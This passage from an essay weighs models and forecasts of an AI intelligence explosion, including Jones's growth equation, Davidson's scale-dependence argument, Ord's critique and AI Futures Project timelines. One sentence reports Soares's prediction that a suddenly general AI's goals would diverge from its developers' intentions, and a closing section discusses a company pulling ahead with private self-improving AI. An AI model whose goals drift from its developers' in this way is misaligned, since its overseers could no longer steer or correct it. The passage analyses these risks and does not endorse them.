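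Measuring one company might not be enough. In a version of Burtsev's model with several developers, improvements spread between them. Suppose that two companies each have a k of 0.7 on their own and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a k of 1.1. Such an explosion would happen across the industry rather than within a single project, as Hanson's view suggests, and secrecy between companies would slow it down.

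### What current forecasts are built from

Recent models of takeoff use history mainly as a source of equations. The most common one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, labour equals computing power multiplied by A, since an algorithm twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With computing power fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

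The number to estimate is therefore the ratio of λ to β, which modellers often call r. If growth has been steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. For example, if efficiency triples every year while research inputs double, r is about 1.6 (ln 3 divided by ln 2), and the model predicts an explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason this estimate could be too high. Some algorithms help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Companies have been enlarging their training runs, so the measured benefit of a new method includes a gain that would disappear if computing power stopped growing. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's 2026 model appears to use about 3.3 times less computing than the 2025 methods would have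 needed, but the gain is only 2.5-fold if the company tests its new methods at the 2025 scale. He considers the effect small because he thinks companies measure progress over short periods. In his example, however, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter (ln 2.5 is 0.92 and ln 3.3 is 1.2). That would reduce an r of 1.2, which is high enough for an explosion, to 0.9, at which progress would fizzle out.

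Ord points out a larger omission, growth in intelligence. Since A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion only in the quantity of research labour. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about Hanson's model of machine workers. Ord treats such models as roughly a lower limit, because AI could work on becoming more intelligent as well. He also shows that their mathematics exaggerates the contrast between outcomes. The usual equation leaves out the possibility that A outgrows every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as it does when it grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A).

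These models still use historical precedent in two places. Ord cites Kremer's work on population as an example of growth that feeds on itself, and Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors to support the assumption that ideas get harder to find. None of the numbers in the models come from the evolution of humans or the origin of life.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies even less on the distant past. Its model simulates how AI changes the speed of AI research. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's study as showing a speed-up of that size, and then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In the median one, AI that a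 company would prefer to its entire human research staff arrives in February 2027. Extrapolating recent trends directly gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Taking everything into account, the group thinks such AI will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Yudkowsky had asked for causal models in place of reference classes, and this is one. Its failure in August shows that a causal model can also be badly wrong about the next three months. The revised forecast depends heavily on one estimate. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, AI's contribution was well below 1.7-fold, and the old model was less wrong than its makers now think.

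### Predictions about minds above the human level

The most important disagreements concern AI that is better than people at all of AI research, which nobody has yet built. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Yudkowsky predicted a sudden change only once such a system existed, and expected fairly ordinary progress until then. Suppose his view had given the smooth trends of the past fourteen years an 80 per cent chance, and Christiano's had given them 95 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now favour Christiano's by only 54 to 46.

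Vinding's claim that there is limited room above the best humans also remains open, as does Byrnes's claim that there is a great deal. Both concern what a superior mind could achieve across science and engineering, which tests with a maximum score of 100 per cent can't measure. Soares predicted that an AI's goals would stop matching its developers' intentions when its abilities suddenly became general. Language models became general gradually, which is some evidence against his account of how the change would begin, but he was describing much more capable systems.

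Concentration could increase once AI does most of the research. The three-month lag of open models arose while people at every company worked at roughly human speed. A company that keeps its best AI private and uses it to build the next one might pull ahead. METR's estimate falls when other companies' models are included, which could be an early sign of this, but METR also offers less dramatic explanations, such as that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models.

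Even if k were reliably measured to be above 1, we would not know how far an explosion would go. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, so k eventually falls below 1 again unless somebody finds a better method. The outcome depends largely on whether that limit lies just above the human level or far beyond it, and the records of the past fourteen years come almost entirely from below the human level.
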